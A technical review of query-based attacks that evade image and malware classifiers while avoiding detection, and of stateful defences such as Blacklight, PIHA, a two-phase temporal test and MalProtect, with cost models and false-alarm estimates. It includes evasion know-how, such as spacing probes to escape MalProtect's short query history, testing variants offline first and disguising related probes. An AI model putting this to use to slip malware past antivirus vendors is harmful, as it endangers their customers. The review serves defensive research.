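Researchers have usually tried to make attacks succeed with as few queries as possible. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong goal when the classifier guards something. A social network hardly notices a user who uploads a thousand harmless photographs, but it may suspend one who uploads ten forbidden ones. They therefore propose the cost

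cost = *Q*total × *c*0 + *Q*flagged × *c*flagged,

where *Q*total is the number of all queries, *Q*flagged the number that the classifier judges bad, *c*0 the small cost of any query, and *c*flagged the additional cost of a flagged one.

They tested the idea on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. An existing attack needed 225 queries, of which the detector flagged 172. Their modified version needed 311 queries, 38% more, but the detector flagged only 79. Under the formula, the new attack costs less once *c*flagged exceeds about 0.92 times *c*0, because it avoids 93 flagged queries but makes 86 more queries in total. At the time, Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations. With that limit, the old attack would have used up about 25 accounts and the new one about 12.

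The modification resembles a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. In a building of 1,000 floors, somebody with plenty of eggs can start in the middle and halve the range with each drop, which takes about 10 drops and breaks about five eggs. Somebody with a single egg must start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, which takes up to 1,000 drops but breaks only one egg. A flagged query in the attack corresponds to a broken egg, so the attacker approaches the boundary from the harmless side and stops when the classifier first flags a query.

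Reducing flagged queries sometimes requires too many queries in total. For one family of image attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but needed hundreds of times as many queries overall. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises such attacks for making millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, since even unflagged queries add up. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects instead that a few hundred flagged queries are already plenty to alert a defender. Both objections are reasonable, and together they suggest that such attacks are worthwhile only in a narrow range of conditions.

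The method also carries over poorly from images to malware. An attacker can gradually blend a harmless image into a forbidden one and get a valid image at every step, but the steps between a harmless program and a malicious one usually aren't all working programs. A typical malware attack starts with a file that the classifier already detects. If it stops at the first clean verdict, every query except the last is flagged, so the attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries only by making fewer queries overall.

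An antivirus vendor can't suspend every customer whose computer produces malware verdicts, because they are the people it is supposed to protect. An attacker whose probe is flagged instead risks the vendor studying the file and recognising related malware. An unflagged probe can be risky too. Microsoft's service scored Bad Rabbit below the blocking threshold, but it had already uploaded the file and soon detonated it. The risk of a malware query therefore depends on how much the vendor collects and what it does with that data, and the verdict the attacker sees is only a rough guide to this.

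### The chance of succeeding unnoticed

A small model combines the difficulty of evasion with the risk of exposure. Suppose that each new variant evades the classifier with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that each failed probe exposes the project with probability *q*. Exposure means that the vendor recognises what the attacker is preparing in time to stop it. To succeed unnoticed on attempt *k*, the attacker must fail *k* − 1 times without exposure and then pass, which has the probability

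[(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]^(*k* − 1) × *p*.

Adding this up over all possible values of *k* gives

*P* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

With an exposure risk of *q* = 0.05, an attacker whose variants evade 2% of the time has about a 29% chance of succeeding unnoticed. If only 0.5% of the variants evade, the chance falls to about 9%. With no risk of exposure, both attackers would eventually succeed, after an average of 50 and 200 attempts respectively. The 5% risk is an illustrative assumption, and the true figure surely varies between vendors and attackers.

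When *p* and *q* are small, *P* is close to *p* / (*p* + *q*), so it depends mainly on their ratio. Starting from *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.05, either halving *p* or doubling *q* lowers the attacker's chance of success to about 17%. A vendor that finds its classifier hard to improve can therefore compensate by watching more closely, and vice versa.

Private testing changes the ratio in the attacker's favour. By the earlier estimate from the AV-Comparatives scans, a pass offline raised a sample's chance of passing Microsoft's online scan from 1.9% to about 18%. With these figures as values of *p* and *q* still at 0.05, the attacker's probability of success rises from about 28% to 81%. This calculation is rough because the samples were not successive variants of one file, but it suggests that an attacker gains a great deal by discarding variants that fail offline before the vendor can see them.

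The assumption of independence is certainly wrong, because some files are easy to disguise and others stay detected however long the attacker tries. In tests by Scano and colleagues, 66% of the newer apps evaded one classifier within 10 queries. If every further group of 10 queries had given the remaining apps the same chance, 88% would have evaded it within 20 queries and almost 99% within 40. The measured rates were 77% and 85%. Against another classifier, the rate was 94% after 10 queries and did not rise by 40.

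Such differences lower the average chance of success. Suppose that half of all projects have *p* = 0.04 and the other half can never succeed. The average *p* is still 0.02, but the average chance of succeeding unnoticed is about 23% instead of 29%. Attackers with files that can never succeed keep probing until the vendor notices them or they give up.

Attackers who learn from the classifier's answers are more likely to succeed unnoticed. If *p* starts at 0.02 and rises by one percentage point after every failure, their chance is about 62%, compared with 29% if *p* stays fixed. Access to scores helps the attacker most here, because each score shows whether the last change was an improvement.

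Similarities between probes can also help the vendor, because variants of one file tend to resemble one another and a second or third probe may reveal what the first did not. Suppose *p*, the chance that a probe succeeds, stays at 0.02, and a single failed probe has only a 1% chance of exposing the attacker's project. If the vendor judges each probe separately, the attacker succeeds unnoticed about 67% of the time. If the vendor can connect the probes, and the risk of exposure therefore rises by one percentage point with each failure, the attacker's chance drops to about 21%. An attacker who knows this will try to make the probes look unrelated.

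## Detecting a series of related queries

To connect an attacker's probes, the vendor has to keep a history of queries and compare each new query with it. This is called stateful detection. Researchers have developed it mostly on image classifiers, where an attacker tries to change a picture so slightly that people still see the same thing but the classifier gets it wrong. Without access to the model, the attacker often needs hundreds or thousands of nearly identical queries to find such a change, and ordinary users seldom send queries in that pattern.

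### Comparing a query with its neighbours

Most later work builds on a detector that Chen, Carlini and Wagner described in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They designed it for an online service that requires an account and returns only a label, such as "dog" or "truck".

The detector begins by encoding the query. A neural network, the encoder *E*, turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images to minimise

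‖*E*(*a*) − *E*(*a′*)‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*E*(*b*) − *E*(*c*)‖²),

where the double bars measure distance, *a′* is a rotated, shifted or otherwise altered copy of *a*, and *b* and *c* are different pictures. The left-hand term is small when an image and its altered copy lie close together. The right-hand term disappears once different pictures are at least *m* apart. Comparing the pixels directly would be simpler, but a slight shift of the picture changes so many pixel values that an attacker could easily make two copies look unrelated. The encoded lists also take up less space, and the service doesn't have to keep its users' pictures.

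The detector then finds the 50 earlier queries from the same account that lie closest to the new query *x*, and averages their distances from it:

*D*(*x*) = (‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*₁)‖ + … + ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*₅₀)‖) / 50.

If *D*(*x*) is below a threshold, the detector treats the query as part of an attack. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of queries if somebody submitted all the training images in random order, and they acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. The service cancels the account either immediately after a detection or after a random number of further queries. The delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query triggered the detection.

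The researchers tested the detector with two attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images. Both attacks always succeeded eventually. One needed 14,720 queries on average and set off the detector 288 times, and the other needed 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks therefore caused one detection for every 51 queries, which means the detector reacted almost as soon as it had 50 earlier queries to compare. The detector made the attacks harder to carry out, because the attacker would have needed a new account after each detection.

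An attacker who wants to keep a single account can avoid detection by waiting for the service to delete old queries. If it deletes them after 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise set off the detector 97 times takes 97 × 100 = 9,700 hours, or more than a year. Finishing even that quickly requires knowing in advance which queries would cause a detection.

None of this helps against a transfer attack, since the attacker sends no earlier probes to compare. Chen and colleagues suggested combining their detector with a classifier trained to resist such attacks. This reduced the success of one transfer attack from 74% to 14%, but the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

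### Spreading an attack over many accounts

The detector's protection depends on how much a new account costs. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) traced an attack of 328 queries in which the attacker opened a new account after each ban. The detector by Chen and colleagues caught 6 of the queries, and the service answered the other 322. An attacker who learned how many queries an account could safely send would avoid the bans by switching accounts before exceeding that number.

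In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested six attacks against the same detector. The attacks succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases and used 2 to 21 accounts. Chen and colleagues had counted hundreds of accounts, but the newer attacks needed only 67 to 1,063 queries on average, and some had easier goals, such as causing any wrong label instead of a particular one. Because each account allows roughly 50 free queries, this defence becomes easier to defeat as attacks need fewer queries.

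Attacks on malware classifiers can be even shorter. The Android attacks described earlier averaged 10 or fewer queries per app. A detector that needs 50 similar queries would miss such an attack on a single file, even if the attacker used only one account.

Pooling queries from all accounts would remove the benefit of switching accounts. However, the detector by Chen and colleagues compares each new query with every stored one. Li and colleagues found that this took about 12 seconds per query on a server with a million stored images, while classification took 0.05 seconds.

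### Blacklight's fingerprints and PIHA's perceptual hashes

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to search a shared history quickly. It gives each image a fingerprint in the following way:

1. It adds a secret random value to each pixel value and rounds the result to one of a few levels, which removes most very small changes.
2. It lines up the values in a single row and moves a window along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. With a window of 20 values, this gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 overlapping segments.
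3. It computes a hash of each segment and keeps the 50 numerically highest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. It looks for these hashes in a table of all earlier fingerprints. If more than 25 of the 50 match those of one earlier query, it rejects the new query.

Changing a single value affects only the hashes of the segments that contain it, so two nearly identical images share most of their hashes. Keeping only the highest hashes works like random sampling, because nobody can predict hash values without the secret, but it selects mostly the same hashes from both images.

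Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a new query against a million stored ones, and the time hardly depended on how many were stored. A million fingerprints need about 2 GB. At that rate, a day's queries to Microsoft's cloud service in 2018 would fill about 4.6 TB, which a large vendor could afford. A false alarm also does less harm to honest users, who lose one answer instead of their account.

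Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks on four collections of images. It detected every attack, usually within 2 to 8 queries, though one slow attack took 18 to 42 queries to detect. When the service rejected the queries that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight also detected three attacks on a text classifier of film reviews after two queries, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. A service cannot keep query records forever, so the researchers also considered an attacker who stops after each rejection and resumes when the service clears its records. With a daily reset, the fastest attack would take about three years.

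*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with a perceptual hash, a short code that stays similar for images that look alike. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023), PIHA blurs the image slightly, keeps only the hue of each pixel, and adds up the values in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels. It then records how each block compares with the blocks around it. Like Blacklight, PIHA searches a history shared by all accounts and rejects queries that are too similar to an earlier one.

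PIHA's blurring and adding up cancel out much of the fine noise that an attacker spreads over a whole picture, whereas the same noise can alter many of Blacklight's segments. In Hooda and colleagues' tests on small images, PIHA could detect a larger share of attack queries than Blacklight. But Feng and colleagues found that some unmodified attacks succeeded against PIHA in up to 39% of cases, while none succeeded against Blacklight. Perceptual hashes can also be too tolerant of differences between images. A simpler one that Li and colleagues tried flagged 67% of the harmless frames in a set of videos.

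### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A similarity detector has to flag an attacker's near-copies but not harmless images that happen to look alike. Hooda and colleagues proved a limit on how well it can do both, first for a simple detector that rounds pixel values and then for a broader class of detectors.

In the general case, the attacker takes a natural image and adds a random change δ, whose components are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation β. The detector computes features *H* for each image and flags a query if they lie within a distance τ of an earlier query's features. The theorem also assumes that distances between features roughly follow distances between images:

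*K*L × ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ ≤ ‖*H*(*x*₁) − *H*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *K*U × ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖.

The constants *K*L and *K*U state how far the features may compress or stretch the original distances. Let *M* be the average distance between two natural images. Let α_fp be the probability that the detector wrongly links two natural images, and α_det the probability that it links an altered image to its original. The theorem can then take this form:

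α_det ≤ probability that ‖δ‖ ≤ (*K*U / *K*L) × *M* / (1 − α_fp).

The limit follows from two conditions on the threshold τ. The detector can catch the altered image only if ‖δ‖ is at most τ / *K*L, so a higher threshold catches larger changes. But a higher threshold also links more natural images, and keeping the false positive rate at α_fp requires τ to be at most *K*U × *M* / (1 − α_fp). The limit rises if the defender accepts more false positives and falls if the attacker makes larger changes.

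The theorem is a rather weak practical guide. If an image has *d* values, a typical random change has a length of about β√*d*. The limit only falls clearly below 100% when this length is comparable to the distance between two unrelated pictures, and most attacks make far smaller changes. The limit also barely changes with the false positive rates that matter for antivirus. Reducing α_fp from 1% to one in a million changes the right-hand side of the inequality by only 1%. A trade-off exists, but the theorem doesn't show how much detection a vendor must give up to reach one false alarm in a million.

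α_fp is defined for one pair of images, but a real detector compares each query with a whole history, so the chance of a false match can be much higher for a query than for a single pair. If the chance is one in a million for each pair and the comparisons are independent, a query compared with a million stored images has about a 63% chance of at least one false match.

The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Hooda and colleagues measured false positives for Blacklight and PIHA on samples of up to a million images. Neither detector exactly satisfies the theorem's assumptions, because a small change to an image can change its hash abruptly. Still, in every setting the detectors caught more attack queries only by flagging more harmless ones, and this trade-off worsened as the attacker's changes grew. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs, both did poorly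 once the changes exceeded a fairly small size.

Larger changes also make the attack harder, because the classifier's answers then give attackers less information about the image they are trying to disguise. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knew most of Blacklight's settings and altered each query enough to escape detection. The attacker's search wandered and never found an evasive image. Detection can therefore slow an attack even when it misses the individual queries, as long as the attacker has no better way to make them look different.

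### Queries that look unrelated

Researchers have since found better ways to evade detection. The weakest is query blinding, in which the attacker submits disguised versions of each query. Its most successful form still set off the detector by Chen and colleagues 97 times on average. OARS, an attack by Feng and colleagues that adapts to the detector's responses, raised the highest success rate against Blacklight and PIHA to at least 99% on each of three image collections. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Blacklight detected none of the queries in its attack, which uses only the classifier's labels.

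The OARS result shows that a rejection helps the attacker by revealing that two queries were too similar. An antivirus vendor could instead return a normal verdict while it examines the related files. This would deprive an adaptive attack of the rejections it relies on, but the verdicts would still help the attacker. Rejecting queries would also be awkward for an antivirus product, because the client is waiting for a verdict on whether a customer may open a file.

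Feng and colleagues also attacked an industrial-device malware detector that arranges a program's bytes as the pixels of an image. With OARS, five of six attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time, though one of those five had already reached 91% without it. These attacks also altered the programs as if they were images, so the figures don't establish that the resulting files would run. Detectors designed for malware features, such as MalProtect, have to define similarity differently.

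Three newer image detectors resist OARS, according to their developers. But Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found attacks that worked against all three. The strongest detector, AdvQDet, uses a large neural network trained to recognise altered copies to compare images. It let through only 4.5% of attempts by a standard attack, and those images had fooled the classifier on the first query, before the detector had any earlier queries to compare them with.

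A new attack by Ali and colleagues raised the success rate to 39% when the attacker could restart several times, and to 75.5% with more restarts and more visible changes. Randomly cropping each image before analysing it reduced the 75.5% success rate to 49%. These attacks used the classifier's scores, so they would be harder to carry out against a product that returns only verdicts.

Similarity-based detectors have tended to look very strong until someone designed an attack specifically against them. One could still help a vendor, because criminals may not know it exists or how it works. But the near-perfect results in the original papers mostly come from tests against attackers who weren't trying hard to avoid that particular detector.

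### Adding the pattern of scores over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) addresses a different weakness. A detector that considers only similarity can't distinguish an attack from the thousands of nearly identical pictures that a security camera produces. Raising the similarity threshold would reduce these false alarms but help attackers who vary their queries. The proposed defence therefore accepts many false alarms at first and then examines how the classifier's scores change over time.

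The first phase works much like Blacklight but with more randomness. The program rounds pixel values more coarsely, decides partly by chance whether to round up, and compares randomly chosen segments of the image. It keeps these choices secret so an attacker can't easily work out which changes would make two similar images look unrelated. It groups similar queries, and a group moves to the second phase once it contains 15.

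In the second phase, the program takes the class that the model assigned to the first image in the group and lists the model's score for that class in every later query. The scores for camera pictures should vary without a regular pattern. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so scores that are close in time tend to be related. The defence measures this with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test that computes

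*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) × Σ *r*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*),

where *n* is the number of queries, *r*ₖ is the correlation between scores that are *k* places apart, and the sum runs over several values of *k*. A large *Q* is unlikely if the scores are unrelated. The program reports an attack when the probability of such a large value arising by chance is below 2.5%.

The vendor can run this test even if the attacker sees only verdicts, because the server computes the scores either way. But a harmless series might also follow a trend. For example, the scores for footage of a street at dusk could drift steadily as the light fades.

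Lee and colleagues tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Three use only the classifier's labels (Boundary Attack, HopSkipJumpAttack and a HopSkipJumpAttack variant designed to evade Blacklight), and two use its scores (Square Attack and SimBA). The researchers mixed the first 50 queries of each attack sequence with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera pictures.

The defence reached an average true positive rate of 1.00 on both collections. Its average false positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet, compared with 0.31 and 0.42 for Blacklight at its standard settings. The paper's summary reports the higher of these two averages as "at most 0.06", although the false positive rate reached 0.09 in the worst single case, Boundary Attack on ImageNet, where the true positive rate was 0.98.

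The paper defines the false positive rate in two conflicting ways. It first defines it as the share of harmless queries that the defence flags. In describing this test, however, it defines it as the share of flagged queries that are harmless, and the true positive rate as the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack. Those two shares would have to add up to 1, but the reported rates of 1.00 and 0.06 do not. The first definition is therefore more plausible, and 0.06 would mean that the defence flagged 6% of harmless queries.

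In another test, Lee and colleagues judged whole sequences of 50 queries. On each image collection, the defence flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones, which were made up of random images, noisy copies of one image, or successive camera pictures. Blacklight also flagged every attack sequence, but it flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones too.

The defence also withstood OARS. Neither of two adapted attacks succeeded within 50,000 queries, even with the second phase switched off. However, the same two attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% with only a few thousand queries on average. Lee and colleagues may therefore have used a weaker version of OARS than the original. They also did not test the defence against the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues.

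### False alarms at antivirus scale

The published false positive rates are hard to compare because they refer to different cases and different harmless traffic.

| Detector | Harmless traffic | Cases counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Training images in random order | Queries | 0.1%, by design |
| Blacklight, tested by Li and colleagues | A million ImageNet photographs | Queries | 0.37% |
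| Blacklight, tested by Li and colleagues | Video frames, without exact copies | Queries | 1.74% |
| Blacklight, tested by Lee and colleagues | Random images, noisy copies and camera pictures | Sequences of 50 queries | 63–66% |
| AdvQDet, tested by Ali and colleagues | Pictures of three kinds of speed-limit sign | Queries | 32–100%, depending on sign and threshold |
| Two-phase defence, tested by Lee and colleagues | Ordinary images and camera pictures | Probably queries | 0% on CIFAR-10, 6% on ImageNet |
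| Two-phase defence, tested by Lee and colleagues | Random images, noisy copies and camera pictures | Sequences of 50 queries | 0% |

A rate that looks low for single queries can be high for sequences. If Blacklight wrongly flags 0.37% of queries, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 queries is

1 − (1 − 0.0037)⁵⁰ ≈ 17%.

Lee and colleagues in fact found that it flagged 18 of 100 sequences of random ImageNet pictures. The close agreement may be partly luck, but it shows why a rate means little without its unit. The kind of queries matters just as much. AdvQDet confused signs for different speed limits, which look almost the same, and its false positive rate on them was far too high for practical use, even at the stricter of two thresholds.

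A false positive rate of 6% of queries would be unmanageable for an antivirus service. At Microsoft's 2018 query volume, it would produce about 138 million false alarms a day. If one query in 100,000 belonged to an attack (23,000 a day) and the detector caught them all, only about one alarm in 6,000 would be genuine. If the 6% is instead the share of alarms that were false, it still would not apply to ordinary traffic, where attack queries would be far rarer than in the test.

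The perfect result on sequences is encouraging but rests on a small sample. A detector that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%. Researchers would need about three million harmless sequences with no false alarms to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. Those sequences would also have to come from the service itself, because results on camera pictures are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on the files that customers scan.

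How many false alarms a vendor can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. A false alarm is a significant problem if it blocks a customer's program or takes up an analyst's time, but it may matter very little if it only triggers one more automatic check on a group of files. A stateful detector could therefore be useful as an early filter even if its error rate is too high to use it for blocking.

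The two-phase defence saves memory by discarding groups that have not received a query recently. With billions of queries to process, it might discard a patient attacker's group before the group reached the 15 queries needed for the second phase. Keeping every group for longer would prevent this, but would also give unrelated harmless queries more time to accumulate in the same group.

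## Detecting probes of a malware classifier

Detectors designed for images look for near-copies, but successive probes of a malware classifier can differ greatly. Malware authors can add large amounts of unused content, which changes the file's features but not what the program does. A detector that relies on overall similarity may treat two versions of the same malware as unrelated. But the parts that steal passwords or encrypt files must stay in some form, and a detector can use them to connect the versions.

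The distance between two probes depends on the attack. Scano and colleagues repaired the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which then changed 21 to 27 features on average to evade two Android classifiers. But because it copied whole blocks of code from harmless apps, it altered more than 900 components of a typical app. Scano and colleagues' own attack, also using full knowledge of the classifiers, altered about nine components and made the app 0.17% larger. A useful detector would have to recognise both kinds of probe.

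### How MalProtect scores a query

In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) proposed the first stateful defence designed for malware classifiers. They began with evidence that methods designed for images work poorly on malware. Three image attacks failed completely against a malware classifier because the researchers had to undo every change that was impossible in this kind of data or would have broken the program. A simple attack designed for malware evaded the same classifier more than 80% of the time.

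MalProtect checks each query before it reaches the classifier. It keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users in one history, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. It then computes six scores, each of which should be higher for a probe than for an ordinary file.

The distance score looks for near-copies. The distance between two files is the number of features that only one of them has. If *d* is the distance from the new query to the closest one in the history, and *D* is the average distance between files in the training data, then

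distance score = (*D* − *d*) / *D*.

If training files differ by 100 features on average and the new query differs from an earlier one by 5, the score is (100 − 5) / 100 = 0.95.

The sharing score deals with attackers who add unused content to push their probes apart. MalProtect finds the earlier query that has the most features in common with the new one. If they share *m* features, and two training files share *M* on average, then

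sharing score = (*m* − *M*) / *M*.

With 35 shared features and an average of 20, the score is (35 − 20) / 20 = 0.75. Adding content can't lower this score, because the features the malware needs are still there.

Two further scores rise with the padding itself. If the new file has *n* features and the average training file has *N*, the first score is (*n* − *N*) / *N*. The second is (*n* − *C*) / *C*, where *C* is three standard deviations above the mean number of features in the history of recent queries, a level that few ordinary files should exceed.

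The last two scores use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a list of features and then tries to reconstruct it. It is trained on ordinary files, so it should make larger errors on unusual combinations of features. One score compares the error on the new query with the largest error on any training file. If the new query's error is 0.30 and the largest training error is 0.20, the score is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.20 = 0.5. The other score compares the new query's error with the mean error plus three standard deviations for the queries in the history.

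To see how the scores complement one another, suppose the attacker keeps all 35 features of an earlier query. The averages above imply that a typical training file has 70 features.

| Score | Attacker adds 5 features | Attacker adds 90 features |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Sharing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Number of features, against training files | −0.43 | 0.79 |

Padding defeats the distance score but raises the score for the number of features, and the sharing score stays the same. Rashid and Such describe the scores as lying between 0 and 1, but their formulas can give negative values, as here, or values above 1. This probably matters little, since a statistical model can learn from values outside that range.

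That model, the decision model, combines the scores. One version uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an attack as

1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*S*₁ + … + *w*₆*S*₆)),

where *S*₁ to *S*₆ are the scores and the training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The other version uses a small neural network. The researchers trained both on more than 1,000 sets of scores, which they produced by running simulated attacks and ordinary queries through the system.

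When the decision model reports an attack, MalProtect by default returns a malware verdict without consulting the classifier. This looks like an ordinary failure to the attacker, who may not realise that a detector is involved. A harmless program that triggers a false alarm also gets a malware verdict.

### What the experiments found

Rashid and Such attacked six classifiers using 234 malware samples from AndroZoo and 229 from DREBIN, both collections of Android apps, and 230 from SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. The classifiers already had some protection, for example because their training had included disguised malware.

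The researchers compared MalProtect with three earlier methods. The first was a simple rule that flags any query within 10 features of an earlier one, used as a stand-in for detectors such as Blacklight. The second was the detector by Chen and colleagues without its image encoder. The third was PRADA, which checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution and was originally a defence against people who copy a model by querying it.

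In the black-box attack, the attacker knew only the classifier's verdicts and roughly what kind of features it used. The attacker added randomly chosen features from harmless programs. The evasion rate was above 60% in most cases with the earlier defences, but peaked at about 18% with MalProtect. In the grey-box attack, the attacker also had the training data and began with features that are common in harmless files.

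| Collection | No stateful defence | Distance rule | PRADA | Chen and colleagues' detector | MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| SLEIPNIR | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| DREBIN | 91% | 71.3% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 6% |

These are evasion rates for the grey-box attack, averaged over the classifiers. The figures without a stateful defence are the highest averages the attack reached, and those for MalProtect come from its better results, so the comparison somewhat overstates MalProtect's benefit, but the difference is still large. MalProtect took about six queries to detect an attack on AndroZoo or SLEIPNIR and two on DREBIN.

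Six queries may still be too many, because at its usual speed MalProtect would have reacted only after some attacks by McFadden and colleagues' program had finished.

It is also unclear how much of MalProtect's protection comes from connecting queries. When the researchers measured each score's influence, the autoencoder error relative to the training data ranked first for both decision models on all three collections, above the similarity scores. This autoencoder score doesn't use the query history, so much of MalProtect's success may come from recognising strange files one at a time. That would still be useful, and could even catch some transfer attacks, but a vendor could do it without storing any queries.

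The simulated attacks probably produced strange files that were easier to spot, because at each step the attacker added a random number of features, which could be a large part of everything available. An attack that alters about nine components should produce files that look much more ordinary. Scano and colleagues left attacks on stateful defences to future work, so nobody has yet shown how MalProtect would perform against theirs.

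Rashid and Such tested an attacker who knew exactly how MalProtect worked. This attacker added fewer features at a time and removed some of the old ones, so that the probes would lie far apart but still resemble ordinary files. The evasion rate hardly rose, and in some cases fell as the attacker removed more features, probably because some of those features had made the file look harmless. The test covered the two Android collections and one classifier.

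This result is encouraging but not very strong evidence. An attacker with complete knowledge could adapt much more directly by running a private copy of MalProtect and submitting only files that pass it.

The attacks also took place entirely in feature space. The researchers reversed any change that their rules classed as harmful to the program, and they cite earlier work in which more than 60% of samples made under such rules still ran as expected. So a substantial minority of the simulated evasions might not correspond to working malware. Changes to real programs also have side effects, such as the hundreds of extra components in the repaired attack, which could make the probes easier to detect or harder to connect to one another.

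### False alarms and cost

According to Rashid and Such, MalProtect's false positive rate for harmless queries stayed close to that of the classifier alone. PRADA's was much higher on nearly all the collections, which suggests that it resisted attacks partly by flagging most queries. Accuracy with MalProtect stayed above 90% as disguised malware rose from 10% to 90% of queries.

Those tests provide little evidence about the rates an antivirus vendor needs. In the mildest one, 10% of queries were disguised malware and half of the rest were harmless, or about 450 harmless files in 1,000 queries. Even with no false alarms among 450 files, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%. At Microsoft's 2018 query volume, that would be 16 million false alarms a day.

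The detector needs little time or storage when the history is small. In the worst case, a verdict took about 0.4 seconds for AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR and 0.6 seconds for DREBIN, and a powerful graphics processor cut this to between 0.21 and 0.41 seconds. The reported storage for 10,000 queries is 0.08 MB, or 8 bytes per query. That is too little to record which of 10,000 or more features a file has, so the figure probably leaves out most of the data. Even if each query took about 100 bytes, enough to list 50 features, the history would take up only 1 MB.

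### Ten thousand queries pass in a moment

A history of 10,000 queries is far too short for a large vendor. At 2.3 billion queries a day in 2018, Microsoft's service received about 26,600 a second, so the history would cover

10,000 / 26,600 ≈ 0.38 seconds.

If an attacker waited one second between probes, the history would never contain two of them at once. In the worst case, MalProtect's check takes about as long as the period the history would cover.

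Rashid and Such acknowledge that an attacker could space out probes to escape the history, but consider this less practical because the attacker would need to know the history's size and spend time waiting. That may be true at a small service, but at a large vendor the ordinary pause while an attacker changes a file and tests it again would be long enough to escape the history.

Storing more queries is affordable. At 100 bytes each, a day's queries would take up about 230 GB. Comparing them is the difficult part, because MalProtect's checking time grows in proportion to the history. A history of one day would be 230,000 times as long as the one in the experiments, and a single check would take

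230,000 × 0.4 seconds ≈ 26 hours.

A longer history would also raise the distance scores of harmless queries. The more files a vendor stores, the closer the nearest one will be to any new query. Many customers have the same popular programs, and every repeated query about one of them would have a distance of 0 and get the highest possible score. The vendor would have to exclude files it already knows and retrain the decision model for the longer history.

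Setting known files aside would greatly reduce the volume, but a history of 10,000 entries would still fill too quickly. Microsoft blocks 4.7 million new malware files a day, and these alone would fill it in about three minutes. Limiting the history to blocked files would also leave out the probe that finally passed.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) handle long query histories more selectively in *Query Provenance Analysis*, a method for image classifiers. Their detector links each query to the most similar earlier one, keeps the most suspicious groups of queries in memory and moves the rest to disk. It still clears its records every 24 hours, which they admit may let slow attacks through. It also took about 20 queries on average to detect an attack, more than many malware attacks need.

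### Honest developers also test one version after another

A programmer who repeatedly compiles, runs and fixes a new program produces a series of unfamiliar, very similar files. This pattern can be hard for a similarity detector to distinguish from that of a malware author.

No public figures seem to exist on how alike such successive builds are, but there is good evidence on finished releases. *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2026) collected 73,610 compiled files from 248 open-source projects and compared files using TLSH, a fuzzy hash from Trend Micro. At a commonly used threshold, 27.7% of pairs from the same project counted as similar, compared with 0.2% of pairs from different projects. Files from the same project could be years apart or come from different compilers, and TLSH similarity fell as the number of code changes between releases grew. Builds that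 a developer makes ten minutes apart should therefore be much more alike than these releases, and a detector would probably link most of them.

Honest developers presumably also far outnumber malware authors. If there were 100 honest developers for every malware author, and everyone tested equally often, a detector that flagged every series of related files would catch a malware author in only about 1% of its flags. The ratio is an assumption, but unless it is far too high, most flags would still be false alarms.

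Verdicts can help distinguish developers from attackers, because most honest builds are judged clean from the start, while a query attack usually begins with a detected file. But a developer whose program causes a false alarm may also keep changing and resubmitting it until the warning disappears. With MalProtect's default response, that developer could get stuck, because each new build would resemble the earlier ones and receive another malware verdict, and the next attempt would look like part of the same attack.

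A vendor can also consider whether the developer has a digital certificate with a good record or has released software that many customers use. New developers have neither, and attackers have tried to fake a certificate's reputation with artificial traffic. A series of similar files therefore justifies an extra automatic check, but not a block.

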